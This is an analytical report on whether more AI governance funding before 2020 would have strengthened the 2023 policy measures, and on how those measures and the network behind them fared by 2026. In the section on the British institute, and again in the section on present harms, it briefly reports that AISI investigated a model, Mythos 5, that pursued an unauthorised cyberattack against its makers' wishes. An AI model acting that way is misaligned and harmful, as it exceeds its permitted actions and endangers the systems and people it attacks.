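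These warnings reached more politicians in three months than GovAI's papers had in five years. The warnings needed little policy research. The March letter listed some measures in one paragraph, including audits and tracking of large pools of computing power, and the May statement proposed none. But the warnings were partly connected to the early network, because Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations. So they are better evidence against funding more research centres than against early spending in general.

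More campaigning might not have changed what Congress cared about either. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Congress followed the public's attention to AI in general and to its economic effects, but not to ethics, even though members of Congress were paying more attention to ethics themselves. Politicians may respond mostly to public concerns that match their own.

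Congress was the main obstacle to binding rules in the United States, and the network was weakest among Republicans. After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser wrote that his team had searched for years for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risks and had found only a few it thought worth funding. He said millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work. A critic replied that Muehlhauser did not know most of the people who could do it, partly because of earlier choices by the funder and its main donors. Spending before 2020 could have built those contacts if the critic was right, but if suitable groups were as scarce as Muehlhauser believed, there would have been few for extra money to support.

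Early researchers might also have prepared for the wrong technology. The most famous AI system of 2016 was AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until 2019 or GPT-3 until 2020. A bigger GovAI might have produced more work like the windfall clause, and a bigger CSET might have produced more forecasts that growth in computing power would slow down. This objection counts more against extra research than against extra training, because trained people can move to a new subject more easily than a finished paper can be adapted to one.

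### A rough estimate of what more money would have bought

Suppose, purely for illustration, that funders had spent an extra $40 million on AI governance between 2016 and 2019, at $200,000 for each person-year of work. That pays for 200 person-years, or 100 people for two years each. If a fifth of them held relevant government posts in 2023, that makes 20 officials. If similar people would have filled three-quarters of those posts anyway, the net gain is five officials.

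In general, the net gain is

*N* = (*B* ÷ (*c* × *y*)) × *g* × (1 − *r*),

where *B* is the budget, *c* the cost of a person-year, *y* the number of years of support for each person, *g* the share who end up in relevant posts, and *r* the share of those posts that similar people would have filled anyway. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Net extra officials |
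| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a person-year | $200,000 | $300,000 to $150,000 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Years of support each | 2 | 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Share in relevant posts in 2023 | 20% | 5% to 40% | 1.25 to 10 |
| Share of posts similar people would have filled | 75% | 95% to 50% | 1 to 10 |

The last assumption matters most over these ranges and is also the hardest to check. The $40 million produces a quarter of an official if the last two assumptions are both given pessimistic values, and 20 officials if both are given optimistic ones.

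The cost is the easiest to check. CSET's original grant was $11 million a year, and it had about 50 staff by 2021, or $220,000 per person. Hiring 100 people over four years also looks possible, since CSET alone hired half that many in under three. The share who would have reached government is less certain. Four of the six CSET people whose careers are easiest to follow did so, but they are easy to follow because they were prominent. The government would probably have been more likely to find someone else to do the job of a senior figure like Jason Matheny than that of a younger specialist like Saif Khan.

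Five officials could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where they worked. Two specialists in Britain's technology department in 2022 would have given it expertise it lacked, but the same two might have achieved nothing in a large American agency with no instructions to work on AI. A few people also have far more influence than average, as Tarun Chhabra did on the chip controls. The formula leaves out the 80 people who would have been outside government, some of whom would have advised officials, as Jeff Alstott did from RAND.

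### Research, training, advocacy and general-purpose models

The effect of the extra money would also have depended on what funders spent it on. Research is cheap and can be useful long after it is written. Khan's work on chips, for example, became useful once he and his colleagues were in office. GovAI's papers on the distant future had no similar way to influence policy.

Training people for government was probably the safest choice, because a trained official could adapt when language models became important. The main drawback was the delay, and some trainees would have left for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

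The case for advocacy is stronger for 2023 than for the years before 2020. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of online essays by the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group, estimates that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The essays argue that good ideas do not spread by themselves and that most governance research is too abstract to help politicians, but they accept that a new field needs some abstract research first. An advocate in 2018 would have had few specific measures to ask for, and even the funder did not know which ones would do good.

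A more recent campaign gives some idea of what advocacy can achieve. From December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI had about three people briefing British politicians. In sixteen months they persuaded 125 politicians from several parties to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and prompted two debates in the House of Lords. That is a lot for three people, but they have not yet obtained a law. They started after ChatGPT, when politicians had a reason to listen. Campaigners in 2018 would have found it harder to get meetings, although some of their contacts might have lasted until 2023.

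Governments most lacked work on general-purpose models, and the need for it was also the hardest to foresee. But researchers could have done some of this work without knowing that the most important systems would produce text. OpenAI had shown by 2018 that the computing power used to train leading systems was growing very quickly. Researchers could have worked out how to track large computing clusters, protect trained models from theft or test a system before release. In hindsight, this would probably have been the best use of extra research money.

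### How funders choose governance grants

A bigger budget would have helped less if funders chose their grants badly. The head of the Center for AI Policy accused them of this in 2025, after Open Philanthropy and other funders had turned the group down. He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also complained that the funders sent rejections without scores or a clear standard. He had spent five years helping American counties choose homelessness projects, where independent judges scored each application against published criteria. He wanted AI funders to do the same, but with the freedom to overrule the scores if they explained why.

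Open Philanthropy had told the group that it did not expect the group's work to make enough difference to justify the money, given that donations for lobbying are scarce and get less favourable tax treatment. Another funder worried that grantees would do whatever scored well on the criteria, such as holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A third pointed out that few qualified people want to choose grants full-time, and that part-timers take as long to recruit and assess. The critic answered that funders could hire full-time staff from ordinary foundations and ask AI experts for technical advice.

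The critic had lost his funding and was complaining about grants made after ChatGPT, but he identified a real difficulty in judging the early grants. A malaria charity can count infections, while a funder of AI governance may never learn whether a paper or a meeting changed anything. Written criteria would make the funder's reasoning easier to check but would not provide the missing evidence about results.

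*What's wrong with grantmaking*, a forum post from July 2026, argues instead that applicants have to spot a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and show that they are the right people to run it, but few are good at all three. The post recommends separating these jobs, as the Institute for Progress does by paying $10,000 for a published project proposal and then helping to find someone to lead the project. One person replied that people often work harder on their own ideas, though at least one charity incubator has done well by matching founders with other people's ideas.

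Before 2020, Open Philanthropy said it could not find enough good grants. Designing projects itself and then looking for people to run them might have helped, but designing a project requires some idea of what it should achieve, which the funder also lacked.

### What comparisons suggest

Comparing policy topics is the closest we can get to testing whether preparation matters. If it does, governments should have gone further in 2023 on the topics that experts had worked out in advance.

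| Subject | When detailed proposals existed | Legal route | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking equipment | From 2020 | Existing export law | Binding controls in October 2022 |
| Reports on large AI models | From April 2023 | Existing law on defence production | Binding duties in October 2023 |
| General-purpose models in the EU | From late 2021 | A bill already under negotiation | Agreement on a binding law in December 2023 |
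| Licences for American developers | From spring 2023 | A new act of Congress | No law |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Many years earlier | Conditions on federal research money | Duties only for federally funded research |

Whether a legal route existed explains these results better than how long people had prepared. The American reporting rules went from a specific proposal to an order in about six months because the president already had the power to impose them. Biosecurity experts had recommended DNA screening for many years, but in mid-2026 American law still did not generally require it. Preparation seems to have had more effect on the details. The equipment controls followed CSET's advice closely, whereas the order kept RAND's threshold but left out its stronger measures. Five examples cannot settle the question, especially since anyone choosing them already knows how they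 turned out.

Comparing countries gives less reason to think the early network mattered. The EU agreed on the most binding Western rules, even though little of the early philanthropic money went there. Its officials had plenty of advice, but most of it came from companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. China also issued binding rules for public generative AI services in July 2023, with no obvious help from GovAI or CSET. So governments could pass binding rules without this network, though they might have written better ones with it. The imbalance in the EU's meetings suggests that independent experts in Brussels would have had something to add.

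### The argument over Dylan Matthews's essay

Supporters of the early work had the same argument among themselves in 2026, though about AI safety as a whole and not just policy. Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving, wrote that he had been wrong about AI in 2015. He had attended an effective altruism conference that year and worried that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was becoming absorbed in speculation. He now thought the people he met there had been right to expect AI to become enormously important, and that he should trust their predictions more.

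One reader accepted that they had predicted AI's progress well but doubted that they had changed its course. Films had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades earlier, and companies had commercial reasons to make their products reliable. The reader thought Australia might have decided to set up an AI safety institute without any lobbying, because its government talked mostly about deepfakes and jobs.

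A defender pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes such as MATS. He wrote that some of this would have happened anyway, but that getting it earlier was still worth something. Another participant objected that these were steps towards safety rather than evidence of it, and that the reply did not address what would have happened otherwise. The defender conceded part of this and added that AI had not yet caused a disaster that anyone could have prevented.

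The objection is fair, but it applies less to policy than to safety as a whole. Early spending affected the response of 2023 if it changed what governments did, for example through better-staffed institutes, even if it did not make AI safer.

Another participant in the discussion thought a stronger criticism was that early safety work had made the race to build advanced AI start sooner, by helping to inspire or launch leading companies. In an earlier argument about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, one commenter guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter still thought the grant had probably done good, because it gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. If the guess is roughly right, a larger early network that sent many people to AI companies could also have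 brought the policy window forward, leaving governments less time to prepare.

### The likely effect on each part of the response

More early capacity would probably have had little effect on the agenda. ChatGPT, the open letters and the company chiefs brought AI to political leaders' attention, and EU governments had begun addressing general-purpose models before any of that. Extra experts might have shifted attention between risks, especially in Britain, where Rishi Sunak relied on a few advisers. But that would have depended on one or two people having access to him, which a funder could hardly have planned in 2017.

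More capacity would also have done little to give the US federal response legal force. Twenty more fellows would not have given Congress a majority for licensing. But advocates could also have sought binding rules through existing laws or through the states. CSET published its research on agencies' existing legal powers over AI in 2024, and the same work in 2021 might have shown officials how to impose more duties by order. State AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026). The early funders concentrated on Washington, so they probably missed some opportunities in the states.

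More capacity could plausibly have sped up the response, but probably by months rather than years. If RAND or CSET had worked out the reporting rules before 2023, the White House could have started with a firmer draft, but it would still have had to settle the rest of a long executive order. The British government moved from a taskforce to a permanent institute in about six months, so there was little time to save.

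The content of the measures would more likely have changed. Officials had to use definitions, thresholds and tests that experts were still developing, and several more years of work would have given them better ones and more to choose from. The direction of the change is harder to predict. More researchers at GovAI might have pushed for stricter duties on developers, while more researchers at CSET might have persuaded officials not to rely on computing power.

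Implementation is the part of the response most likely to have benefited from more capacity. British officials had to find out by trial and error what access to models they needed, and NIST had to write guidelines for a new kind of testing. Both governments needed people who understood the models and how a public agency works. Such people would have been useful under almost any policy Sunak or Biden might have chosen.

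## Did the measures of 2023 last, and did the network behind them provoke a backlash?

The value of shaping the measures of 2023 depends on how long those measures lasted. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the measure the early network had most clearly influenced, less than 15 months after it was issued. The European law and the British institute were still in place in 2026, and three American states had passed laws with similar aims. Critics on the left and the right attacked the network from October 2023, but Trump would probably have revoked the order even without their criticism.

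### What became of each measure

| Measure of 2023 | Later fate | Status as of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's taskforce and AI Safety Institute | Still testing models, under a new name | October 2026 |
| The companies' voluntary commitments | Never became binding; Trump asked for a new voluntary pact | November 2026 |
| The Senate's private forums | No federal law on frontier AI, but draft bills in both chambers | September 2026 |
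| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025; a 2026 order has some similar tasks | July 2026 |
| The American AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 | Renamed twice, with no permanent leader | November 2026 |
| The Bletchley Declaration | Further summits, and a network of institutes that still meets | July 2026 |
| The EU's AI Act | In force, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 |

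Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in an order called "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duties in Biden's order, so they can have applied for only about a year. In an April 2024 paper, RAND staff had warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

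On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced models. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Biden's order had used computing power to decide who must report. It covered biological weapons and loss of human control as well as cyberattacks, whereas Trump's is mostly about cybersecurity.

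It is also harder for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

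### The two institutes

The American institute survived the change of president. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission was the same under the new name, and saw the decision as a sign of bipartisan support. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

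It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its founders would have been familiar with the tests in 2023, but not with the task of opposing regulation abroad.

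The centre was weak by the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that it had lost two directors since April, one of them within days, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, suggested it needed close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

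Britain kept its institute through a change of government too. The Labour Party replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and in February 2025 the new government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 it published an investigation into why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised cyberattack.

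### The European rules and the American states

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the law gives the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet the duties. Following it is voluntary, but companies that don't must show that they comply in some other way. GovAI reported that Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair in drafting the code for models with systemic risk. GovAI had little visible part in the law itself, so its people mattered more in Europe once officials had to turn general duties into detailed practice.

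In the United States, state legislatures took up some of what the federal government had dropped. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025, and California's law uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

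Laws in three states can affect the whole country because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026).

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

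Congress could also override state laws. The draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would suspend them for three years and write existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft went further. Its negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked Congress in September 2023 for a way to hold back unsafe models. Three years later the Senate draft included one, but it would also remove the state laws that already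 exist.

### Did the network crowd out present harms?

The best-known criticism of the network appeared in October 2023, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended one of the Senate's private forums. She feared that the focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate".

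Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress spends so little time on technology that reformers may get only one chance at a law, and that if they use it on distant risks, they may get nothing for people AI already harms.

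Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Tessa Baker of CSET said that the centre chose its own research and that some of its staff had stressed present harms. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of the groups it funded did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

These replies do not answer Venkatasubramanian, whose point was about the limited attention of Congress, not of analysts. But the events of 2023 give his fear little support. Most of Biden's order was about subjects other than frontier models, and it cited the blueprint that Venkatasubramanian had co-written. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, so catastrophic risks did not use up its one chance to legislate.

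The states offer somewhat better evidence for Raji's side. Governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias, while laws on catastrophic risk passed. But the governors cited the burden on industry, and legislators have also been working on how chatbots treat children and how employers use AI.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, renewed the criticism in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that the two kinds of concern clash because of how longtermists weigh harms. By the longtermist calculation, if an event would affect almost endless future generations, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive now, including any violation of their human rights. They added that the 1% is an opinion, since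 there are no past cases of AI causing extinction from which to estimate it. They also argued that the calculation tends to leave out slower routes to disaster, such as rights abuses that could weaken democracy and leave countries less able to cooperate against any large threat.

The point about false precision is fair, and Luke Muehlhauser's failure to find agreement on goals supports it. But the rest describes a purer longtermism than that of the main funder, Open Philanthropy, which also worked on lead poisoning. It could hardly have justified that work if small chances of extinction outweighed everything else. Loi and colleagues also mention a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich helped to lead the Senate's work on AI, and treat this as direct influence. The placement shows that the fellow had access to Heinrich. Heinrich's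 office said that he decided his own policies and that senior staff always supervised the fellow.

The line between present and future harms has also moved since these critics wrote. In 2023 a model acting against its makers' wishes was mostly hypothetical, but by October 2026 AISI was investigating a case.

### Did it favour large AI companies?

Raji also objected to licensing. She argued that only a few companies could afford to comply, so a licence would entrench the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both. It had funded OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president. Jason Matheny of RAND belonged to the trust that helps oversee the company.

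Levine replied that rules for frontier models put costs on companies with vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would benefit because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. He added that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment into philanthropy. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

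Levine and Raji were partly talking about different companies. A threshold protects a small firm that never comes near it, but a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to cross it and then face the same costs with less money. Which effect is larger depends on how expensive compliance is. There is no practical evidence on this because the United States has not tried licensing. The Illinois law seems closer to Levine's view. Its main duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

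The companies didn't agree on licensing either. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners". This disagreement is some evidence against the view that the network was simply promoting what its friends in the industry wanted.

### Private money in Congress

Ethics watchdogs objected to the Horizon fellowships regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft bills on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the money came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress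 through a foundation that only looked independent.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not choose applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress, which federal law allows.

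In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left this out. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy.

Criticism later came from the right as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon repeated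 that it takes no policy positions.

Skaggs's objection is the hardest of these to answer, because it doesn't depend on proving that any fellow changed a bill. Disclosure would have had little downside for Horizon. Stretton's rule would have had a bigger one, since it would have kept fellows away from the subject on which congressional offices most lacked help. Zwetsloot himself said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts and not need programmes like his.

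### The letter to RAND

In his letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of, among other things, an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. The evidence for this was a RAND report on tracking false information in virtual worlds and two government contracts for research on misinformation. The contracts show that RAND studied misinformation, but not that it censored anyone.

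Cruz also wrote that the order protected established AI companies, and he listed RAND's links to them. Raji had made much the same complaint from the other side politically, and Cruz repeatedly cited Politico's reporting in his footnotes. So criticism that began with researchers worried about bias became useful to a senator who thought concern about AI's harms was a pretext for censorship.

He gave RAND two weeks to describe its role in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. RAND had already answered the general charge about donors in 2023, when Hiday said strict rules kept any funder from influencing its analysis.

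On 19 April 2023 RAND's Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The plan was probably the unsigned licensing proposal that circulated that spring. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the plan was not final, which is an ordinary reason to limit a draft's circulation. But the email seemed to confirm Venkatasubramanian's complaint that the influence of the network behind the 2023 measures was "all kind of hidden".

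### Did the backlash undo the order?

The backlash against the network probably did not cause the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, two months before Cruz wrote to RAND, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The stories about Open Philanthropy were nine months old by then and could have added to the party's hostility to the order, but a president who wanted to undo his predecessor's work did not need them as a reason.

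Trump's choices about what to remove and what to keep also suggest that the network was not his main target. He revoked the whole order, including the parts on discrimination and workers' rights, which RAND had little to do with. But he kept the institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, which was much closer to the network's concerns. His administration later went further than Biden's in at least one case, when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

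The backlash may still have had smaller effects. It could have made Republican offices warier of experts funded by donors they distrusted, or helped persuade officials to drop "safety" from an institute's name. Nobody has measured either effect, and the British government also dropped the word, though there was no comparable campaign in Britain.

The legal form of each measure explains more of what happened. The voluntary promises were never legally binding, and a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Changing the AI Act requires agreement between EU governments and the European Parliament.

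### Would a larger network have been sturdier or a bigger target?

If Open Philanthropy had simply doubled its early grants, the network would probably have drawn more criticism and been no more durable. Critics objected above all to so many experts depending on one donor with ties to AI companies. Doubling the number of those experts would have given Politico more to report, and Biden's order would have been just as easy to revoke.

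More varied funders would have helped with part of this. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of CSET's recorded early funding. If other donors had matched the entire sum, Open Philanthropy's share would have fallen to about 48%, and CSET could much more easily have shown that no single donor controlled it. Donors such as the Knight Foundation, which paid for work on algorithms in criminal justice, might also have brought work on present harms into the same institutions and weakened the criticism about crowding out.

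But few other donors were interested in advanced AI before 2020, and those who were would have wanted some say over the work. A different donor also doesn't always bring a better reputation. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one Eric Schmidt had built, and called it "the same playbook". CSET has since found new donors, but they include Google's charitable arm and Nvidia, whose commercial interests in AI policy are plainer than Moskovitz's were. With different donors, Cruz could still have written about Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust.

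Support from both parties probably offers better protection than having more donors. The Illinois law passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, so a change in the party in power there would be unlikely to threaten it. In Congress, members of both parties have introduced bills in both chambers to establish the American institute in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

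The early network's few Republican connections have been useful since. Michael Kratsios, who had co-written a CSET report, became the White House science director under Trump, and told Congress in January 2026 that the institute would benefit from more resources. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The conservative press still criticised Horizon, but these placements gave it a better answer. A larger network might have been sturdier if extra money before 2020 had gone to people like these, or to work in the states. Muehlhauser struggled to find suitable right-of-centre groups, which suggests that this would have been slow.

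### What outlasted the measures

The network behind the 2023 measures has lasted better than the American order it helped to write. GovAI finished 2025 with 40 full-time staff, and its fellowships drew 18,000 applications that year, nearly double the number in 2024. About 60% of its former fellows had moved into longer-term AI governance work a year after finishing. Some of them would have done so without GovAI, but its figures cannot show how many.

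In November 2025, Jade Leung was still AISI's chief technology officer and had also become the prime minister's AI adviser. But Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the British technology department's only frontier AI researcher, had by then left government and moved to Anthropic to work on international policy.

The methods for testing models have also survived. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. An international network of institutes ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods. AISI now funds research too. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, with £27 million from several partners, chose 60 research projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

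In April 2024 AISI published the code for Inspect, its software for testing language models, and later added dozens of ready-made tests. Other governments and researchers could keep using the software and tests even if Britain closed the institute.
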